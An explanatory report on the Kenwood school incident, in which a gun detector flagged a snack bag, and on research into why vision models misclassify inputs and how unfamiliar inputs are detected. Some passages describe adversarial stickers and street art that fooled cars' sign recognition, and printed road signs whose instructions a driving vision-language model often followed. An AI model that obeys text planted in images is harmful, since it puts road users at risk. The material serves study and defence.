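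The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* says the inspector general found that 99% of alerts were false positives. This slightly overstates the finding as The Banner reports it, because an alert can be correct without requiring a call to the police, such as when the detector flags a police officer's holstered pistol. The share of false alerts is probably still very high.

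According to the complaint, the Kenwood alert had a confidence rating of 90%. If that is typical of the district's alerts, the rating is far higher than the chance that an alert shows a threat. A principal who reads "90%" on her phone could easily mistake it for that chance.

Without human review, the district would send armed police to schools hundreds or thousands of times a year in response to false alerts. But review is difficult when almost every alert is false. In the example, a reviewer who cancelled every alert without looking would be right 255 times out of 256 and would miss the only gun. A reviewer who is afraid of missing that gun may forward any doubtful alert, as Omnilert's staff did with Allen's picture.

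Omnilert says it sends anything that could be a firearm for review because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. That is a reasonable argument for a low threshold, provided that whoever sets it also weighs the chance that a false alert will lead police to point guns at children.

### How many guns it misses

The inspector general's figure covers only the alerts the software raised, so it doesn't show how many guns the software missed. Omnilert has claimed that its product distinguishes guns from phones, hand tools and office objects. No independent measurement of its accuracy appears to be public, either for false alarms or for missed guns.

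In January 2025 Omnilert's software failed to detect the handgun used in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville. The company's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said the gun had not been visible to the cameras, according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. If so, better recognition would not have helped, but a school that buys the system to stop shootings still needs to know how often a gun will be out of the cameras' view. A survivor has sued Omnilert, alleging that it knew or should have known about serious limitations in its system. Futurism also reports that software from ZeroEyes, another company, mistook a middle-school pupil's clarinet for a weapon, and the school went into lockdown.

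A district that sees one real gun a year would need decades to measure the miss rate from experience. Staged tests with replica guns would be much quicker, provided they covered different distances, lighting and ways of carrying a gun. The tests would need to be fairly large, because even if the detector found all 30 guns in a test, its true miss rate in those conditions could be as high as about 10%.

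### A cancellation that arrived second

According to the district, its safety officials validate or cancel each alert, and they notify the police only if they validate it. Other staff receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". In this case, the alert had already gone to 15 people when the officials began their review, so canceling it depended on every recipient noticing a second message.

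If the three reviewers were among the 15 recipients, another 12 people had to notice the cancellation. If each had a 5% chance of missing it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would miss it was 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. With two other recipients instead of 12, it would be about 10%. Most people who miss a cancellation won't call the police, but with thousands of alerts, somebody eventually will.

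Kenwood's principal, Kate Smith, opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. She told investigators that she noticed the cancellation message only after police had cleared the school grounds, and the inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook it. The lawsuit claims instead that she overrode the cancellation, which implies that she knew about it. The inspector general's account seems more likely because the message was easy to miss on a phone, but it depends partly on Smith's own word.

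Her doubts about the object also seem to have been lost before patrol officers arrived. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica, says she wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. Six minutes after she contacted the school's officer, the first patrol officer arrived in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". If both accounts are right, somebody described a possible weapon as a definite one.

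The complaint alleges that the responding officers had the picture but did not review it before drawing their guns. In *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, Kelleher quotes Len Kamdang, another of the students' lawyers, as saying the case is about "how human beings allowed AI to substitute for their judgment". That is fair criticism of the officers if the allegation is true, though officers who expect to meet a gunman are in a poor position to study a photograph, and three people with more time had already studied this one. Omnilert's reviewers misidentified the object, and the officials corrected that mistake. The police came because the correction didn't reach the people who acted on the alert.

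### Whether the system worked

Omnilert said soon after the incident that its system had "operated as designed". The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, also defended it, saying in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that it did what it was supposed to do by raising an alert for people to check. This is true of the detector if its job is to pass on anything that might be a gun. It isn't a good description of the whole arrangement, which is supposed to keep false alerts from becoming armed responses.

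By November 2026 Omnilert was saying that the students' experience "should not have happened" and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". This puts most of the responsibility on the district, which had chosen to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert approved an alert. But Omnilert's product sent the alert and the cancellation as separate text messages, so the company had some control over how easy the cancellation was to miss.

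The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, train senior school staff and police twice a year, and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district agreed to adopt the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and police in November 2025. It had told investigators that principals received training before the system went live, but there were no attendance logs to confirm this.

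Training is probably the least reliable of these remedies, because it depends on people remembering a procedure while they think a student may have a gun. Holding every alert until the district has reviewed it would be more reliable, but might delay the alert by two minutes in a real shooting. Another option would be to send alerts immediately and replace the picture with a cancellation notice if the alert is cancelled, so that anyone who opened the old link would see that it was over.

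### Parkville and the lawsuit

On 7 November 2025, 18 days after the Kenwood incident, an Omnilert alert led police to search Parkville High School, in the same district. The alert came at about 5 pm, according to Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security in Baltimore County* (2025), which relays local television reports. According to the AI Incident Database, students moved to a supervised area while officers searched the school and found no weapon. Moving students away was a much safer response to an uncertain alert than surrounding a student with guns drawn.

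Allen and his three friends sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, the school board, Smith and several police officers, and the claims include unreasonable search, false arrest and negligence. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the case is in Baltimore County Circuit Court, which has not yet ruled on the allegations.

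The students want damages and an order that would stop the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. The three-year, $2.6 million Omnilert contract ends in 2027, so the district may have to decide whether to renew it before the court reaches a judgment.

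## How training data and learned features produce these errors

The Kenwood lawsuit may settle who was responsible for the police response, but a trial is unlikely to establish why the detector reported a gun. Researchers have mostly studied such errors in their own models, because they can change the training data and measure the effect. The table lists the main cases so far, to check how well the explanations from this research fit them. Its fifth column rates the evidence for the cause of each event, not for the event itself.

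| Case | Kind of input | Error | Likely cause | Evidence for the cause | Component mainly at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign on a shirt | Depiction | Probably a false positive | Looks like a road worker's sign | Weak | Detector, or none if stopping was a sound precaution |
| Stop sign on a billboard | Depiction | False positive | Too few pictures of signs labelled as pictures | Weak | Detector |
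| Stickers on a stop sign | Adversarial | False negative | Pattern exploits learned features | Strong for research models, mixed for cars | Classifier or detector |
| Street art that passes for a sign | Adversarial | False positive | Pattern exploits learned features | Strong for two cars | Detector |
| Pedestrian with a bicycle in Tempe | Rare scene | Detected, but in the wrong class | Software discarded earlier positions | Strong | Prediction |
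| Stopped school bus | Familiar scene | Drove on after stopping | Rule against blocking priority vehicles | Moderate | Decision |
| Closed freeway lanes | Rare layout | Some false negatives | Unknown | Weak | Recognition, decision or both |
| Vehicles in fog and glare | Degraded image | False negative | Lost contrast | Moderate | Detector and visibility check |
| Faces in cookies and curtains | Face-like pattern | False positive | Crude features, low threshold | Good for older detectors, anecdotal for products | Face detector |
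| Black people labelled as gorillas | Group scarce in the training images | Wrong label | Too few photographs | Moderate | Classifier |
| Businesswoman on a bus | Depiction | False positive for a pedestrian | No check for a person on foot | Moderate | Rule applied after recognition |
| Snack bag reported as a gun | Small object in a hand | False positive | Position of the hand | Weak | Detector, then the handling of the alert |

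In the Tempe, school bus and Ningbo cases, the main fault came after the software had detected something, so theories about how networks learn to recognise objects can't explain them. Those theories might explain the other cases.

### Why rare scenes stay rare

A few kinds of road scene, such as following a car in daylight, are very common, and a huge number of others are each very rare. Researchers call the rare ones the long tail. Collecting more footage adds examples of them only slowly, because most of it shows the common kinds.

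A simple model shows how slowly. Suppose there are endlessly many kinds of scene, and that the kth most common kind has a frequency of 0.61 ÷ k². The most common kind then makes up 61% of scenes, the second 15% and the hundredth 0.006%. If a company collects n scenes at random, the chance that the next one belongs to a kind missing from the collection is

sum over all kinds of p × (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 0.69 ÷ √n

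where p is the frequency of each kind. The last column of the table applies this to a fleet that meets 10 million scenes a day.

| Scenes collected | Chance that the next scene is of a new kind | New kinds of scene met per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1,400 | 6,900 |
| 100 million | 1 in 14,000 | 690 |
| 10 billion | 1 in 145,000 | 69 |

In this model, a hundred times as much footage reduces the number of surprises only tenfold. The model underestimates surprises because it counts a kind of input as known after a single example. But I invented the frequencies, and if the real frequencies of rare inputs drop off faster, surprises will also decline faster as footage increases.

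 The true shape of the tail is unknown, partly because it depends on what counts as a separate kind.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) studied pictures from 20 automatic cameras in the American Southwest. The data had a long tail, with a few species making up most of the pictures at each site, and the mix differed from site to site. Classes with more training examples had lower error rates. To reach the same error rate on pictures cropped to the animal, the classifier needed about 500 examples of a class at familiar sites and 10,000 at new ones. That twentyfold difference is rough, because the number of examples explained only about a quarter of the variation in error.

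Rarity may partly explain Uber's unstable classification of Elaine Herzberg and Waymo's trouble with closed lanes, though neither company has published counts of similar scenes in its training data. It doesn't explain failures in fog and low sun well, since both are common. In the Google Photos case, the former employees said that Black people were rare in Google's training images. Because Black people are not rare in the world, Google could have closed that gap with ordinary photographs.

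### Texture, outline and background

A network may lack a good answer for a scene because such scenes are rare in its training data, but which wrong answer it gives depends on the features it has learned. Some of these are shortcut features, which predict the label in the training data but not in general. Training keeps them because they lower the loss.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested for one such shortcut in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They combined photographs of objects and textures into 1,280 pictures with conflicting clues, such as a cat's shape filled with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified the same pictures.

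Of the answers that matched one of the two clues, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard network of the period. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. Many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks.

The bias toward texture came largely from the training images. The team repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures followed shape 81% of the time. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet have little need to use shape. Even a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary pictures. When a network of this type was trained and tested on repainted pictures, the figure was 10.0%.

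In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the conflict test was unfair. The texture filled the background as well as the object, and it carried some colour and pieces of outline. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert's team instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

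A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when the team smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6 by 6 grid it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The team concludes that these networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the shapes of an object's small parts.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A network that keeps 83% of its accuracy when an object's outline is cut up and rearranged can't depend heavily on that outline, which was much of Geirhos's point. The studies disagree mainly about whether the small patterns the network uses are texture or local shape.

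Better training and design closed roughly three-quarters of the gap between networks and people on this test. With the finer grid, a ResNet-50 trained by modern methods kept 62% of its accuracy, and a newer network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65%. Some other recent networks still depended strongly on local shape. The test also used only pictures that were easy for networks before being altered.

Texture bias doesn't clearly explain any case in the first table. A stop sign on a billboard, for example, has the right outline, colours and lettering, so its texture and shape don't conflict.

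#### Animals at unfamiliar sites

Classifiers can also use the background as a shortcut. In an example from Beery's team, a commercial classifier correctly labelled a cow in a pasture, with a score of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "beach" or "water" but never "cow".

To measure the problem, the team trained a classifier on pictures from ten of the camera sites, then tested it on other pictures from those sites and on pictures from nine new ones. The species and region stayed the same, so the main changes were the background, lighting and camera.

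| Test | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Classification error, whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Classification error, cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |
| Average precision of a detector | About 77% | About 71% |

Cropping removed most of the background and more than halved both error rates, but the classifier still made over twice as many errors at new sites as at familiar ones. Background therefore probably isn't the whole explanation, though the crops still contained some of it, along with the site's lighting. The detector handled new sites better, which suggests that finding an animal depends less on its surroundings than identifying it does.

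More training pictures from the same sites hardly helped. The classifier correctly identified 80.6% of the cropped animals at new sites when trained on a quarter of the pictures, 83.0% with half, and 83.4% with all of them. Increasing the number of training sites from two to ten also made little difference, though the team expected that training on many more sites would narrow the gap.

Later work suggests the problem persisted. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) report that accuracy can collapse in a new region, where unfamiliar species add to the effect of new backgrounds. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the 2018 pictures to test whether models can handle a change of region.

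The billboard that stopped Andy Weedman's Tesla doesn't fit this pattern. A detector that relied heavily on a stop sign's usual surroundings should have missed one in an advertisement, as the classifier missed the cows on the beach. The Tesla apparently used too little context. A context shortcut more plausibly explains the error at Kenwood. If most guns in the training pictures were in someone's hand, a hand in the right position could have raised the gun score for whatever it held.

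### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Stickers that fool a classifier can look meaningless to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many adversarial patterns work because they contain real clues to the label that people can't perceive.

They define a feature as any calculation f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

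average of y × f(x) > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the most damaging small change, δ, to each image:

average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) > 0

Suppose a faint pattern has the value +1 in every cat picture and −1 in every dog picture, so it predicts the label perfectly. If an attacker can shift the value by 3 with an invisible change, a cat picture's value can become −2 and a dog picture's +2, and the pattern then indicates the wrong animal. Ordinary training does not penalize a model for using such a pattern, because nobody attacks the training images.

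The team's best-known experiment tests whether such features exist in real photographs. It used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and went as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the normal pictures.
2. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and choose another class, say cat.
3. Change the pixels very slightly until the classifier labels the picture "cat". A person still sees a dog.
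4. Store the picture with the label "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures alone.
6. Test the new network on normal pictures with correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled. Yet the new network trained on it scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing. If the tiny changes were meaningless, it should have done no better than guessing. The changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real cats, and the network learned to use them.

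In that version, the team chose each new label at random. In a harder version, they labeled every dog "cat" and gave each of the other classes a fixed wrong label too. A network that had learned what people see would label normal dogs as cats and score close to zero, but the trained network scored 43.7%. This result is more convincing because the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer.

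Gabriel Goh, whom Ilyas's team cites, found that a little information from the visible features can leak into random labels and account for a small part of the accuracy. The harder version also addresses this objection because its wrong labels are fixed, so any use of the visible features should lower the score.

Other objections limit the theory more seriously. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial images, and a new network could not learn to classify normal pictures from them. Some attacks therefore don't use features of this kind, as Ilyas and colleagues accept. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features are useful in the way natural ones are. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from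 them alone.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of these features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the classifier has learned something sensible but gives too much weight to a detail that an attacker can easily change.

Ilyas's theory predicts that an attack designed for one network will often work on another, because both learn similar fragile features from similar data. His team found support for this in five types of network. However, most of the stickers that Wang's team transferred from research detectors to cars failed. This doesn't refute the theory, since the cars' memory for signs may have protected them. But we can infer little about a finished product from the theory alone. The stickers were also large and visible, unlike the changes in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

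### High confidence far from the training images

Softmax can give a teapot a high stop-sign score because its output depends only on the gaps between the raw scores. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a large family of networks, multiplying the values of almost any input by a large enough number produces a score arbitrarily close to 100%.

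These networks use a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative numbers with zero. Together with the network's weighted sums, ReLU divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every raw score follows a straight-line formula.

Multiplying all of an image's pixel values by a growing factor, α, moves the input outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line can't return to one it has left. There are finitely many regions, so the line eventually enters one it never leaves. From then on, each raw score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the fastest rise, the fastest-rising class's lead over all the others grows without limit, and softmax pushes its score towards 100%.

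For example, suppose two classes start with equal raw scores, which then rise by 0.3 and 0.1 for each unit of α. The gap is 0.2α, so the leading class gets a probability of 88% at α = 10, 99.3% at α = 25 and 99.995% at α = 50, even though the image has not become any more like that class.

Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, and Hein's team also ran tests. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gave its own test pictures an average top score of 94.9%. It gave photographs of house numbers 80.0% and smoothed random noise 82.5%, though neither belonged to any of its classes. A network trained on handwritten digits gave noise only 46.3%. But when the team searched for small changes to the noise that would raise the score, both networks reached 100%.

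The team also multiplied the pixel values of noise images until the CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, then moved the values back into the permitted range. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these images. So the weakness can appear in valid images, though the proof doesn't guarantee it.

This result is now partly outdated. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class prevents the effect. Hein's theorem also doesn't cover the transformers in vision-language models, though that doesn't mean their confidence is reliable.

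None of the product failures fits the theorem well. Fog usually lowers a detector's scores, so the danger is a missed vehicle rather than a confident wrong label. The alert at Kenwood reportedly had a 90% rating, but it came from an ordinary security-camera picture that wasn't obviously far from the training images. Detectors can also be overconfident about familiar-looking pictures, which the theorem doesn't cover.

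### Dogs with five legs

Vision-language models learn from far more varied material than the networks in these older experiments, but they make a related error when a familiar object has an unfamiliar detail. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models of the time on pictures such as a five-legged dog and an Adidas logo with four stripes. All five models answered every question correctly in a check with unaltered pictures, but their average accuracy on the altered ones was 17.05%, and about three-quarters of their answers matched the usual version of the object.

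That average includes a set of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored about 51%, close to guessing. Without those questions, the average falls to 11.4%. For animals with an extra leg, the average was 2.12%.

The models' image-processing parts seem to have captured the extra leg. A simple classifier that the team trained on the internal values from such parts counted the legs with 95.26% accuracy, so the information was available even though the models' answers didn't reflect it. Removing the background raised average accuracy by 21 points, to 38%, which suggests that the surroundings helped trigger the familiar answer. The later models GPT-5 and Grok-4 made similar errors.

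*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on the altered ones. The openly available Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6% on the altered pictures, the best of the models highlighted in the paper.

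These scores don't show that models improved from 17% to 50% in a year, because the two tests use different pictures and questions. Several details do help to explain the error:

- About 77% of the wrong answers on altered pictures gave the object's usual count, so most were not random miscounts.
- Models gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of pictures with a part removed, but only 22% to 36% of those with a part added.
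- Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the model's expectation came mainly from the picture.
- Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points.

Poor counting still explains some of the errors. On altered pictures, accuracy was 69% when the right answer was two and 20% when it was seven or more. The models also ran without step-by-step reasoning in the main test. Turning it on for four of them raised accuracy by an average of only 3.8 points.

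Results also vary widely by subject, so a single score for altered pictures can mislead. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 counted correctly in only 15.1% of altered pictures but correctly answered 85.1% of questions about altered industrial images.

#### When printed words change the answer

When Vo's team also printed the subject's name on the altered pictures, such as "Adidas" with the four-striped logo, accuracy fell by another two to six points. The name was only a hint, whereas the signs that the Santa Cruz team showed to DriveLM contained instructions, which the model often followed.

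A likely reason is that a vision-language model converts the picture and the user's request into the same kind of internal values and processes them together. Its training rewards it for following written requests. Nothing automatically marks words in the picture as part of the scene rather than a request, so the model has to learn the difference from examples. A model driving a car can't ignore all printed words, because it has to obey signs like "Stop" and "Road closed".

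### Whether more data would solve the problem

Some evidence supports the hope that larger models and more varied data will remove these errors. Burgert and colleagues found that models trained on pictures together with text relied on features most similar to those people use. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), which collects tasks that are hard for such models, newer GPT and Gemini models mostly outscored older ones. In most of the openly available model families that Alzahrani's team tested, larger models did better on altered pictures.

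But larger Gemma-3 models did worse than smaller ones, and Vo and colleagues found the same for two other model families. These comparisons also vary model size rather than the data, so they test only part of the claim.

More data of the same kind could even preserve the error. Suppose one dog picture in 100,000 shows five legs, and the visual evidence in a particular picture favours five legs over four by 1,000 to 1. The odds of five legs are then

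1,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/100

so "four" is the better guess, despite strong evidence for five. Collecting ten times as many pictures from the same source would only measure the 1 in 100,000 more accurately. Better detection of the legs would help, as would a training set with more altered dogs.

This can't be the full explanation. Alzahrani's team warned the models that some pictures had been altered and told them to count only what they saw. If five-legged dogs made up even a tenth of the pictures, the odds in the example would rise to about 111 to 1 in favour of five. A model that weighed the evidence properly should have improved greatly after the warning, but average accuracy rose by only 4.3 points.

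People misperceive things too. In a timed version of Vo's test, they scored between about 45% and 96%. Alzahrani and colleagues report 97.5% for people on altered pictures, but that figure is for the majority answer of 25 people. If each person were right only 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. A single person's lead over a model is therefore probably smaller than the reported 48 points.

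The reply that people make mistakes too is a good argument against demanding perfection, but a weaker defence of a particular product, because people and models fail on different inputs. Most people in Ma's survey saw no real sign in the street-art patterns that misled the cars. Drivers may therefore not be ready to correct an error they would never make themselves.

### Cases that nobody has explained

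The shortage of photographs of Black people in Google's training images is the best-supported explanation for errors in a real product, though the evidence is limited. Nobody has shown that any of the four explanations fits Carr's shirt, Weedman's billboard, Waymo's closed lanes or the snack bag at Kenwood. A lack of labelled depictions is a reasonable guess for the shirt and the billboard, and rarity for the closed lanes, but the companies have the data needed to check. Waymo could group road closures by how many similar examples its training data contained and compare the error rates. If the rates were as high for closures with many examples as for those with few, rarity would be the wrong explanation.

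Researchers understand the sticker attacks better because they could examine the network directly. They still don't know whether the stickers exploit features that many networks learn or blind spots in a single one. To find out, they could adapt Ilyas's experiment by training a new network on stop signs with these stickers, labelled as speed limits, and testing whether it recognises ordinary speed-limit signs.

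## Methods for noticing unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can guard against errors they can't explain. One way is to have the software also score how closely each image resembles the training images, and to distrust the output when the score is low. Most of the methods below work on an already trained network without retraining it.

### Scores for familiarity

The simplest score is the network's highest softmax percentage, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*:

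score = largest p(class)

Suppose the threshold is 70%. The stop sign in the earlier softmax example had percentages of 78.6, 17.5 and 3.9, so the software would accept it. It would flag a picture with 45, 35 and 20. But it would also accept the teapot, whose percentages were the same as the stop sign's.

The score can still be useful, because it only has to rank familiar pictures above unfamiliar ones. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier for handwritten digits, its top percentage averaged 91%. That is absurdly high as a measure of confidence, but a randomly chosen digit still outscored a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

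Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replace the percentage with a number called energy, which is lower for familiar pictures. In its usual form,

energy = −ln(sum of e^(raw score) over all classes)

The stop sign's raw scores were 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Their exponentials add up to 9.41, so the energy is −2.24. The teapot's raw scores were each 7 lower, so its energy is 7 higher, at 4.76. A threshold of 0 would accept the sign and flag the teapot. In a real example from the paper, a classifier's top percentage was 100% for a familiar photograph and 99% for a photograph of a house number, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, respectively.

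Energy helps identify unfamiliar pictures only if they get low raw scores. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar pictures. However, the usual training loss depends only on the gaps between raw scores, so adding the same amount to all of a picture's scores would change its energy without affecting the loss. Training therefore often gives familiar pictures lower energy than unfamiliar ones, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

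Other methods use the features that the network calculates just before its raw scores. The nearest-neighbour method scales each picture's list of features to length 1, then finds the distance to the kth closest training example:

distance = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …)

Here a and b are the two lists. Suppose there are only two features, k is 2, and the training examples are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). A new picture with features (0, 5) becomes (0, 1) after scaling. Its distances to the examples are 1.41, 0.89 and 0.63. Because k is 2, its score is the second smallest distance, 0.89. Another picture, with scaled features (0.96, 0.28), scores 0.36. A threshold of 0.6 would flag only the first picture. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features. A related method, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a picture is from the average of its class and gives less weight to differences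 that are common among the training examples.

### Two measures of success

Researchers usually compare these scores using two measures. The first, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), is the chance that the method gives a higher familiarity score to a randomly chosen familiar input than to a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect method gives 100%. Suppose four familiar pictures score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and four unfamiliar ones score 7, 4, 2 and 1. The familiar picture has the higher score in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 81%.

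The second measure, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the method accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. FPR stands for "false positive rate", which is confusing because "positive" here means familiar. A false positive is an unfamiliar input that the method failed to flag, and the 5% of familiar inputs that it rejects are false alarms.

The same improvement can look much larger in FPR95 than in AUROC. In tests by Liu and colleagues on six sets of unfamiliar pictures, switching from softmax to energy reduced average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%.

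A false alarm rate of 5% would also be far too high for a car. At 30 frames a second, it would produce 90 false alarms a minute if the car checked each frame separately. A simple model shows what happens when engineers choose a more practical threshold. It assumes that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, with the gap between their averages measured in standard deviations.

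| Gap between the averages | AUROC | Unfamiliar inputs accepted with 5% false alarms | Unfamiliar inputs accepted with 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 74% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 92% | 36% | 96% |
| 3 | 98% | 9% | 76% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.9% | 39% |

Even with an AUROC of 98%, the method would miss about three-quarters of unfamiliar inputs if it were limited to one false alarm per 10,000 frames. Combining several frames would help, though less than if the frames were independent.

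### Results for whole images

Many researchers test these methods with OpenOOD, a standard set of tests. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) lists its image collections for classifiers trained on ImageNet. Two "near" collections, SSB-hard and NINCO, contain classes that resemble ImageNet's, and three "far" collections contain pictures that are less similar, such as close-ups of textures.

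*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports these results for a recent method that uses a vision-language model.

| Familiar pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO (near) | 84.2% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | 96.7% | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 91.8% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits (far) | 100.0% | 0.0% |

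The perfect score for digits is not very informative, because a handwritten digit is easy to tell from a photograph of a lorry. On NINCO, the method accepted most of the unfamiliar pictures. The bell-curve model fits these results quite well. For an AUROC of 84.2%, it predicts an FPR95 of about 59%.

Older methods show the same difference. *RankOOD* (2025) reports that the softmax baseline accepted 54.8% of near pictures and 35.4% of far ones. Mahalanobis distance did much worse, at 79.1% and 61.7%.

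In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 methods on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways. No method was best for every network. The type of unfamiliar picture explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of method and network explained another 21%. A developer therefore has to test methods on the network that the product will use, rather than simply choose the winner of a published benchmark.

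A more accurate classifier isn't necessarily better at flagging unfamiliar pictures. AUROC tended to rise with accuracy among the less accurate versions, up to the standard network's accuracy of 76.2%. Above that, AUROC fell slightly as accuracy rose, though the correlation was very weak.

Krumpl and colleagues also found that the softmax baseline often flags familiar pictures as unfamiliar when they are hard to classify. Its average AUROC was 90.7% when they compared unfamiliar pictures with familiar ones that the network had classified correctly, but 67.7% when the network had misclassified the familiar ones. For GRAM, a method that uses features from many layers, the figure was 89.7% in both cases. The softmax score might suit an app that needs to catch any probable mistake, while GRAM might suit one that needs to detect new kinds of object.

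### Why look-alikes get through

A classifier can distinguish dogs from horses using features such as the shape of the muzzle, without any features that distinguish dogs from foxes. It may therefore compute nearly the same features for a fox as for a dog. The fox will then get a high softmax percentage and a low energy and be close to the training examples, so all three scores fail for the same reason. More detailed features could help, but training on dogs and horses does little to produce them.

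*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) establishes a more general, theoretical limit. It examines when a method trained only on familiar examples can get arbitrarily close to the best possible result, given enough of them, and proves that no method can do this for every possible combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

The most intuitive obstacle is overlap, where the same picture could come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar group. A tight crop of the stop sign on Jason Carr's shirt might match a crop of a real sign almost exactly, and any rule that uses only the crop has to treat the two alike. Which answer causes fewer errors depends on how often each kind of sign occurs, and we can't learn that from examples of real signs alone.

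The problem can remain even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. A finite collection of images leaves gaps, and a new picture in one of them could be an ordinary scene that nobody has photographed yet or something unfamiliar. The paper proves that some cases without overlap are still unlearnable if there is no upper limit on the number of inputs a rule might accept as familiar. The proof doesn't strictly cover real cameras, because the number of possible 8-bit images is finite, but no company could collect more than a tiny fraction of those images.

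*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) allows the number of examples needed to depend on the particular distributions, instead of requiring one number that works for all of them. Several of the negative results then become positive, and the paper gives methods for those cases. Perfect detection remains impossible where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. In practice, a method has to rely on some assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like, and it can fail when the assumption is wrong.

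### Unknown objects on the road

With object detectors, most methods can score only the boxes the detector draws, so they can't flag objects it ignores. Suppose a picture contains ten unknown objects, and the detector ignores nine and labels the tenth "car". A method that flags that box has caught every mistake it could examine, but it gives no warning about the other nine objects.

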